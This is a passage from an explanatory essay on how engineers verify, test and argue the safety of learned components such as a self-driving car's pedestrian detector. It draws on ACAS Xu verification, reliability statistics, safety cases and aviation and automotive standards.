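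Almost all of these images look like television static, and a car will never encounter them. Cofer lists a method that restricts testing to the much smaller region where real data is concentrated. This makes testing more efficient, but engineers have to estimate the region from images they have collected. If none of those images show dark coats, the estimated region may leave out images that do.

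A better objection is that a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs to a network, so engineers don't have to check them one by one. The proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers every pair in the same way.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a system that determines how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft, the *intruder*. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

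Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Which of the 45 networks is used depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The network scores five options, and the one with the lowest score becomes the new advice. The options are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

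Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered this insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the tested points. They wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that searches a region of inputs for one that violates a stated property. Any violation it finds gives engineers a concrete example of a failure, and if it completes the search without finding one, the property holds for every input in the region.

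The difficulty comes from the network's 300 internal nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum and then applies a *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If engineers knew which nodes had positive sums, they could describe the whole network with linear equations and solve them with *simplex*, a standard method. But 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations of positive and negative sums, or about 10^90.

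Reluplex avoids trying most of these combinations by making a guess and repairing it. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, x, and two internal nodes. Node A outputs max(0, x), node B outputs max(0, −x), and the network outputs their sum. They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. Reluplex sets every value to 0. The output is too small, so it raises the output to 0.5.
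2. The output must equal the sum of the two nodes, so it raises node A's output to 0.5.
3. Node A now outputs 0.5 although its own input is 0, which violates the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises the node's input to 0.5.
4. Node A's input is x, so x must be 0.5. Node B's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. All the conditions now hold, and the answer is x = 0.5.

If Reluplex has to repair the same node five times, it splits the problem into one case where the node's sum is positive and another where it is not. It also tracks the range each value can take, which often shows that a node can be in only one of the two states. After splitting on about 10 percent of the nodes, Reluplex could often settle all the others without further splits. It is still very slow in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

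They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks checked |
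| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the one network checked |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network checked |

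Over all ten properties, Reluplex completed 130 proofs, found 36 violations and timed out on 5 checks. The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network did not match the original table. Simulations had already shown this mismatch, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

Premise 3 is therefore false for some networks. Engineers can rule out certain failures for every input in a region, including untested inputs. Cofer describes a later analysis of another collision-avoidance network, built by Boeing, which also found a failure condition. The aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

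### How far the proofs have scaled

Developers of verification programs compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) listed 13 programs and 30 sets. The 2026 sets still include the ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes each, although the original checks took from seconds to days. The ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, about 10,000 times as many.

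The properties have not grown in the same way. For ACAS Xu, a property covers a class of encounters, such as all those with an intruder directly ahead within certain limits. For VGG-16, the property is that small changes to the pixels of one chosen photograph do not change its classification. Some problems allow changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel.

Suppose engineers prove that a component gives the same answer for a 100 × 100 image when each pixel becomes at most one shade lighter or darker. The proof covers about 3^10,000 images, or 10^4,771, far more than anyone could test. But these are only about one in 10^19,311 of the possible images, and they all look the same to a person. If the original image shows a woman in a red coat at noon, the proof doesn't cover images of her in a black coat at dusk.

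The 2026 competition also includes an object detector, which is closer to the pedestrian example. Its designers simplified YOLOv2, a well-known detector, by replacing its main part with a much smaller network that processes images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after small changes to the image. For a car, the property would also have to cover the box's position, since a box in the wrong place can cause a crash.

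A few of the problem sets avoid defining inputs as pixels. In one, the designers joined the network that steers a taxiing aircraft to a second network that generates camera images. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then check every position within a range, as with ACAS Xu. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so a team using this method for the pedestrian detector would have to show that the generator produces realistic dark coats, rain and parked vans.

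Premise 3 therefore holds for present-day vision systems, though no longer just because of the number of inputs. Cofer draws a similar line when discussing regulation, suggesting that the most safety-critical aviation uses could begin with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images.

### What a proof leaves out

A verification program is *sound* if every property it declares true is true. Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In a common number format, (10^16 + 1) - 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 - 10^16) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies precision and the order of operations as the two main issues. A network on a car's chip may therefore behave slightly differently from the network in the proof.

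Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem occurs in practice by finding inputs that violated robustness claims a verification program had made about a trained network. Katz and colleagues had acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee soundness because it used rounded arithmetic. In 2026 the competition's organisers still found that results in borderline cases could change with the details of the computation.

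The verification program may also contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one set of problems contains hidden violations to catch unsound programs. Such checks are even more important because the program that came second was largely written with an AI coding tool over two months.

Rounding errors are usually small, and better tools may bring them under control. The larger gap is in what the engineers chose to prove. The ten properties of ACAS Xu do not cover requirements that nobody wrote down. They also concern only the advice the system gives, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision.

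### When failure is only partly defined

Goodloe explains that if engineers can state precisely what a system must do, they can deduce which behaviours are undesired and belong on the failure list. He calls a requirement that engineers can refine to this point an *actionable specification*. Engineers cannot make this deduction from a set of training examples.

ACAS Xu was unusual because its developers could compare the networks with the original table, and aviation engineers already knew how to build a collision-avoidance system. No such table exists for pedestrian detection. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a hybrid design for ACAS Xu, called Safety Net, that aims to compress the table with networks while keeping the stored data correct.

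Even with this advantage, Katz and colleagues had to revise what they counted as a failure. The 35 networks that sometimes rated "clear of conflict" as the worst option strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. The violations were later judged acceptable, so the networks were left unchanged on that property.

The natural objection to premise 4 is that a partial specification, such as the nine-foot limit on a pedestrian's height, can still support a useful list. If engineers prove that the detector never violates such a rule, they can permanently close the corresponding row, and they can do the same for other rules.

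However, few rules of this kind exist for perception. Goodloe suggests that this is one reason why so many researchers verify the same property, *local robustness*:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

Here x₀ is a chosen input, N is the network's answer, and δ is the largest change allowed. The formula requires the answer to stay the same, but not to be right. If the detector misses the woman in the dark coat and still misses her after every small change to the image, it is perfectly robust at that point. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise object that engineers want accurate perception, and robustness is only part of it.

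Goodloe hopes that mathematicians will eventually extract specifications from the data by finding features of its geometric shape that a correct network should respect. He describes this as basic research that will take time to reach industry. Meanwhile, he recommends using machine learning in safety-critical systems where engineers already have an actionable specification. This advice is sound for collision avoidance or fuel management, but it excludes the pedestrian detector.

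With a partial specification, engineers can therefore complete only parts of the list. Because images are also hard to check and neurons have no known functions, engineers cannot currently produce a complete list of the pedestrian detector's failure conditions. This conclusion does not apply to every learned component, and engineers may be able to produce a complete list for a small network with a few numerical inputs and a precise specification.

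### Listing the failures of a guard instead

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers cannot understand a large learned component well enough to assure it. They recommend trusting it as little as possible and adding a *guard*, a simpler component that checks what the learned one does and overrides it when necessary. Analysts can then concentrate on the guard's failures.

Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace. A learned component flies it, and a conventional navigation system checks its position. If the aircraft reaches the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. An ordinary FMEA works well for the conventional systems, which may have the wrong position, fail to notice the boundary, fail to take control, or take control unnecessarily. For the hazard of leaving the airspace, nobody has to list the conditions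 in which the learned component makes mistakes, because the conventional systems respond to all of them in the same way.

This works because the guard's only necessary input is the aircraft's own position. A guard for the car at the crossing has to detect whether somebody is in the way, and there are three main ways to do that.

| Source of the guard's information | Can engineers assure the guard? | Weakness at the crossing |
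|---|---|---|
| The detector's own boxes | No | It cannot protect anyone the detector misses |
| A second learned detector | Weakly at best | Both detectors may miss the same person |
| Radar and conventional software | Yes, for a limited task | It may brake late, hard or for harmless objects |

A guard that uses the detector's boxes can stop the car from driving into a person the detector has found. But if the woman in the dark coat has no box, the guard will let the car drive on. A second learned detector with different training data may find her, but then someone must work out when the second detector fails. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the two fail independently, because some scenes are simply hard to interpret.

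The third kind of guard avoids learned perception because it only has to detect a solid object ahead, not recognise it as a pedestrian. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking for this purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and braking for an object ahead addresses only some of these.

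Aviation has an easier version of the perception problem because aircraft can broadcast their positions, while pedestrians do not. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which conventional software checked a neural network's plans and could switch to a backup planner. One test used a deliberately defective network. The software got the intruding aircraft's position from its ADS-B broadcast, so it did not have to find the aircraft in an image. It would need another source of information for an aircraft without a working transmitter.

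Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers, as in a nuclear power plant, where a limitation system tries to correct problems before the emergency shutdown system has to act. In a car, a second learned system would handle most of the detector's mistakes smoothly, and the radar guard would brake only when both had failed. Engineers could also provide several conventional guards for narrow sets of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for heavy traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and choose the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this could be simple enough to do without machine learning, but they have not demonstrated it. If that component chose wrongly, the car would be relying on a guard assured for different conditions.

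The proposal is still the best available answer to an incomplete list, because it has engineers ask which harms the guard cannot prevent instead of when the detector fails. They can often work out those harms with ordinary physics. If the woman steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the car will still be moving at about 39 kilometres an hour when it reaches her, even if the guard starts an emergency stop instantly.

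To prevent that collision, the car must slow down while the pedestrian is still waiting on the pavement. A guard that detects only solid objects in the car's path would not brake for her, and if it braked for every object beside the road, it would stop for signposts. The car therefore still depends on the learned detector to tell her apart from other roadside objects, including in conditions that nobody has listed.

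## Estimating the failures that are not on the list

Engineers can estimate how often a car will fail in conditions missing from the list if they can justify some assumptions about the car and the road.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether those scenarios lead the car to behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
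|---|---|---|
| Known | A man in a bright coat crosses at noon, and the car stops | The lane-keeping model follows old lines at roadworks, and an analyst has listed the problem |
| Unknown | A woman crosses on stilts; nobody planned for her, but the car stops | The detector misses a woman in a dark coat, and nobody has noticed the pattern |

Engineers have to estimate the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. According to Burton, the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal and *validation targets*, test results that would support the claim that the car meets the criterion.

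### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a test car approaches an occupied crossing *n* times and stops every time. If it has the same probability *p* of failing on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

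(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean approaches, the team can claim a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000. One failure in those 3,000 approaches would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or one in 630.

This bound is useful for an incomplete list because it covers every kind of failure, including those nobody has named. However, it applies only to the detector version the team tested and to roads like those in the test. Driving up to the same crossing 3,000 times on sunny afternoons would provide far less evidence than the formula suggests. If the team retrains the detector, the count, strictly speaking, starts again from zero.

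### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, *n* can count hours instead of approaches. A common aviation target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that target, a team would need three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, which would take about 342,000 years with one vehicle running day and night, or about 342 years with a thousand.

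The strict target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system with this failure rate, installed in 1,000 aircraft for 30 years, has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once. An aircraft has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure would give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

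They also examined a possible shortcut, the *reliability growth model*, which uses the improvement from each bug fix to predict how reliable a program will become. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

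The shortcut also assumes that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. Retraining a detector changes far more of it than a typical bug fix does.

Testing can work for a system that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. An emergency shutdown system might receive inputs almost that rarely, but the pedestrian detector processes 30 images a second.

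Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and that the earlier paper is commonly misread as setting a fixed limit.

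### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how much their earlier knowledge could help. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running for another *t* hours without one is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where *a* and *b* describe what the engineers believed before the test. One way to represent complete ignorance is to set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0. The formula then gives a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing an even chance of running for another 1,000.

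Suppose the team needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. If *a* is 1, *b* has to be 999,000. The team must therefore believe before testing that the system has an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours, and the test adds almost nothing to that belief.

A developer's good record can be a source of prior belief. If all of its previous *n* products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the new product has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone established that the old ones met their targets, and both assumptions are doubtful for learned components.

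Combining a good record with a clean test gives more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement was not dramatic. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, which barred engineers from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant had to be safe enough to tolerate that failure rate.

In 2011 they put more weight on another kind of evidence, the probability that a program contains no faults. Proof and careful review can support such a claim for a short program, but not for the pedestrian detector, whose developers expect it to be wrong some of the time.

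### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

If testing has produced failures, the team can use them to estimate how much of the list is missing. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, and he credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

probability that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

where N is the number of failures so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why it works, pick one of the recorded failures at random and pretend that it has not happened yet. It would be new to the list only if no other recorded failure was of the same kind.

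With 2,000 failures and 40 kinds seen once, an estimated 40/2,000, or 2 percent, of future failures will be of a new kind. This is a share of failures, not journeys, so if the car fails on one approach in 1,000, it will meet a new kind of failure about once in 50,000 approaches.

The estimate doesn't depend on how serious the failures are. The missing 2 percent could be false boxes around signposts or could include missed wheelchair users. The team could count only the severe failures, but there may be too few for a reliable estimate. If 3 of 20 severe failures were the only ones of their kind, the estimate would be 15 percent, and one more or one fewer of these one-off failures among the 20 would change it by five percentage points.

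The method also assumes that future failures will come from the same mixture as past ones. A count made in summer is a poor guide to failures in December, and retraining can change the mixture even if the roads stay the same.

The estimate also depends on how the analysts define a kind of failure. If they use only "missed", "false" and "misplaced", every kind will soon have appeared many times and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every failure as its own kind because no two images are the same, the estimate will be 100 percent. Neither figure is informative about the detector. The analysts therefore need to define the categories before they count, in enough detail that different categories lead to different remedies. Even then, people may apply the categories differently, as the two people who labelled agent failures for Li and colleagues often did.

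### When most surprises are rare

Two cars with the same Good–Turing estimate can have very different prospects, for example if one car's unlisted failures come from a moderate number of kinds and the other's come from thousands of much rarer kinds.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare kinds of failure in total | 109 | 4,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 2,000 failures | 1 in 200,000 failures |
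| Kinds seen once after 2,000 failures | About 40 | About 40 |
| Share of failures still unlisted after 2,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Share still unlisted after 4,000 | 0.7% | 1.96% |

Finding and fixing surprises works well for car A, but finding another 2,000 failures in car B barely reduces the unlisted part, because each discovery removes such a tiny share of it. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, has argued that driving may be like car B. He calls the many rare events a *heavy tail*. If he is right, a company could fix every problem its test cars encounter and still release cars that keep running into new ones.

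Ordinary software provides some evidence for this pattern. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fleet of thousands of cars would encounter errors this rare regularly, but a test programme with a few dozen cars might see none.

### Weighting the tests by how people use the system

The methods so far assume that the tests resemble real use. A simple failure rate counts every test input equally, but Burton notes that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs on the road. A team that fills its test set with difficult cases will find more failures and get a misleading rate.

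Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to correct for this. They estimate the *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each input in use. Their formula is the same kind of weighted sum that Ladkin and colleagues used for a program's failure rate, but it adds up small regions of inputs called *cells*:

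λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, λᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input in that cell wrong, and λ is the overall probability of a wrong answer. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. This relies on an observation that images of different classes differ by at least a minimum amount.
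2. Estimate each cell's probability by smoothing the data collected from use.
3. Try random inputs within each cell and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a model that had to classify points in a square. The first data set came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, and they divided its square into 62,500 cells.

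| Data set | Error rate on test points | Estimated probability of error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attribute the lower estimates to the models' robustness, since small changes to a point seldom changed the answer. But the method assumes that its data reflect real use, and if the test points do too, the test error estimates the same probability. A tenfold gap on the sparse data therefore needs more explanation.

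The treatment of empty cells may partly explain the gap. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. The gap is largest when data are sparse, which also leaves more cells empty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions, which are the regions a safety team most wants to find.

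The calculated uncertainty does not account for this problem. For the Siemens data, the upper confidence limit is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. A signer who saw only these two figures would think the failure rate was known almost exactly.

For photographs, there are too many cells to examine each one. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of cells. Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. The method compresses each colour image to eight numbers.

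Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to provoke errors. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error probability for the underwater vehicle. But for a wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, it cut average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can make a model less reliable overall.

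The case studies cover only whether the detector names an object correctly. They leave out where it places the box, how late the box appears and whether it tracks the object over time, all of which matter at a crossing. To simplify the calculation, the researchers also removed images with more than one label. Among other things, they assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify, and that the data represent real use. If the collected images include nobody like the woman in the dark coat, the operational profile will give her almost no weight.

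### Searching for groups of errors

An overall error rate also doesn't show where the errors cluster. Software can search for clusters that nobody has named, using a technique called *slice discovery*. A second neural network converts each test image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The software then looks for groups of similar images in which the detector makes unusually many mistakes, and a person or a language model describes what the images in each group have in common. The search could find a cluster of errors involving dark coats even if nobody had thought to check clothing.

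The search can also turn up groups whose high miss rate is due to chance. Suppose the detector misses 6 percent of pedestrians everywhere, and the software examines 1,000 separate groups of 50 images. About nine groups will have a miss rate of 16 percent or more by chance. The team should therefore collect new images that fit the description and measure the miss rate again before adding a row to the list. The search can't find a group that is absent from the test images, and it needs correct labels to identify which answers were mistakes.

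### Failures that meet no hazard

A detector can fail many times without causing an accident, because most failures happen when nothing dangerous is near. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), at City, University of London and Intel, calculated the size of this effect and found that a car's perception system can fail far more often than the car is allowed to crash.

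Their model describes a car that moves between normal driving and hazards. When a hazard appears, the car either recognises it or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may pass without harm, be recognised late, or lead to an accident. In the simplest version, a hazard that the car recognises at once never leads to an accident.

The researchers took the frequency of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, using only traffic travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour. They counted a hazard whenever two vehicles would collide within five seconds under certain assumptions about braking and acceleration. On average, a hazard lasted about 4 seconds and another 18 seconds passed before the next one began, or about 160 hazards an hour.

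If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it will miss one about every 62 hours. Its modelled chance of having an accident in 9,100 hours is still just under 2 percent, or roughly one accident in half a million hours. This is within the paper's target of one severe accident in 100,000 hours. Popov and colleagues still call the result modest, because human drivers travel hundreds of millions of kilometres between fatal accidents.

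The car's response to hazards it does recognise matters even more. In 9,100 hours the car meets about 1.5 million hazards. If its response fails for one hazard in a million, the probability of an accident rises to about 80 percent.

Some of the other results follow from how the researchers built the model. For example, they found that how long a car overlooks a hazard had almost no effect on safety, because the model assigns the hazard the same chance of becoming an accident however long the car overlooks it. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example, by contrast, the length of the interruption determined whether the cars collided and how fast.

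The chance that an overlooked hazard becomes an accident is also the least supported number in the calculation. Popov and colleagues had no data for it, so they tried values of around one in 10,000 or less. The motorway data contain no pedestrians, and a person on a crossing may be much less likely to escape harm than a driver who can brake or change lanes.

This approach might make testing easier. To show that the car overlooks at most one hazard in 10,000, a team would need it to detect 30,000 independent hazards in a row, which would take about 190 hours on the motorway. Testing the accident target directly would take 300,000 hours without an accident.

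However, the team must also show that overlooked hazards seldom become accidents. To meet the target, no more than about one in 1,600 can do so, and showing this would take 4,800 overlooked hazards without an accident. Because one occurs every 62 hours, collecting them on the road would take the same 300,000 hours. The team can save time only by creating overlooked hazards deliberately, in simulation or on a test track, and it would then have to show that they resemble the ones on the road.

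## What a written acceptance rationale for a learned component contains

NASA's engineers wrote each retention rationale to explain why one known weakness could stay in the design. Engineers who accept the risk of a learned component must do the same for every failure mode on their list and also explain why they believe the list isn't missing a worse one.

For a listed failure, such as missing people in dark coats, the team can measure the miss rate in those conditions, describe the controls and explain why it could not remove the weakness. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), an industry white paper, separates three sources of error that can help with that explanation. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right answer, which calls for a larger network. The training images may be too small a sample, which calls for more images.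 Or the training may have stopped at a worse network than the images allowed, which calls for better training. A team that reports only that collecting more images did not help has therefore ruled out just one of the three.

For failures not on the list, the team can report how it searched for them, how often recent tests found new ones, and how often the car failed for any reason. For example, 3,000 failure-free approaches to occupied crossings support a total failure rate of at most about one in 1,000. If the team estimates that listed failures occur on one approach in 5,000, this record would not rule out unlisted failures being four times as common.

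### From one sheet per item to a safety case

Each critical-item sheet covers one failure mode, and nobody has to argue that the machine is safe with all the accepted risks combined. If a car has 500 accepted failure modes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death in a year, the combined chance is about one in 2,000 a year. Parts that passed NASA's redundancy screens had no sheet.

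A safety case starts from the whole system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such cases for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, build them from three elements. A *claim* states that the system has some property, *evidence* is a fact that supports the claim, and an *argument* explains why the evidence is enough. No single test could support a claim as vague as "the car is adequately safe", so the engineers divide it until evidence can support each part. For the pedestrian detector, the division might look like this:

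| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each listed failure is rare enough, or something else in the car controls it | One sheet per failure mode |
| The listed failures are acceptable when added together | A total over all the sheets |
| Unlisted failures are rare enough | Records of the searches, the share of new kinds among recent failures, and clean approaches |
| The evidence applies to the cars on the road | Version records, and a comparison of the test images with images from the road |

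Bloomfield and colleagues also use a *side claim*, which states why the lower claims are enough to establish the one above them. For example, if a detector found 98.8 percent of pedestrians in a test, an engineer who concludes that it will find 98.8 percent on the road needs a side claim that the test images are representative of what it will see there. Engineers often leave side claims out of a summary to keep it short, although one of them may contain the weakest assumption.

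The sheets are still useful within a safety case because a reviewer can spot an empty box on a form more easily than a missing step in a long argument.

### What current standards and guidance ask for

AMLAS, a method that University of York researchers published in 2021, covers only the learned component. A development team works through six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and writes part of the safety argument at each. Borg and colleagues followed it for their pedestrian braking system. The hazards come from an earlier analysis of the whole vehicle, so any hazard missing from that analysis will also be missing from the argument.

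UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists topics the safety case must address. A developer can argue that a topic does not apply but cannot skip it. This gives some protection against forgetting a topic, but only if the topic is on the list.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI to the two main road-vehicle safety standards. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), developers start with a safety argument and safety requirements, and link each requirement to the data needed to meet it. They must also monitor the system in use and get new approval for any modified version before releasing it.

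The medical-device standard ISO 14971 is the most explicit about residual risk. The manufacturer judges each remaining risk against criteria it set beforehand. If a risk is too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. It then evaluates the overall residual risk and tells users about the significant remaining risks. This works reasonably well for a model that marks tumours, because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit. It works less well for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian hit by the car usually got no benefit from it.

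SAE International and EUROCAE are still writing aviation's standard, a joint document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. An earlier SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE and EUROCAE committees. The committees were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but they missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. European regulation is also unfinished. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, but by September it had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

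The 2025 draft covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes aviation's two highest assurance levels, A and B, so it does not apply to components whose failure might be catastrophic. The committees state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That view suits a component with a precise numerical requirement, but a detector can meet its threshold and still miss the same person for a whole second. A finished model either qualifies or does not, but it may qualify with open problem reports, which record known faults. These reports could serve some of the same purposes as critical-item sheets.

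NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) catalogues evidence about the requirements, the data, the trained model's performance, its conversion into a program for the aircraft, its integration and the checks on each of these. The data, for example, should at least be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. The catalogue does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger, so a team could collect everything in it and still not know whether to accept the remaining risk.

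Two recent reports sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) take different approaches. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers ways to verify learned components and to monitor them in flight so that something else can take over. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, try out a complete argument on a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. They assign it level A, the highest. Their argument uses three *overarching properties*:

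- *Intent.* The behaviour that the engineers wrote down is the behaviour that people want.
- *Correctness.* The system does what the engineers wrote down, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity.* Anything in the system beyond what they wrote down has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify the parts that the requirements did not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore base their argument for it on the failure list. The engineers identify every failure condition of the network and show that a requirement mitigates each one, either in the network or in the equipment that receives its output. From this they conclude that no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm.

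The innocuity argument's conclusion follows only if the list of failure conditions is complete. Paul and colleagues give just two for the network, poor robustness and unfamiliar inputs, and say that a full list was outside the project's scope. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list complete for such systems. A signer should therefore treat the argument as covering only the failures the team found, and ask for separate evidence about the rest.

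### How much remaining risk is acceptable

The team needs evidence of how large a risk is and a rule for deciding whether to accept it. Abbaspour and colleagues name several such rules that developers use with the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448.

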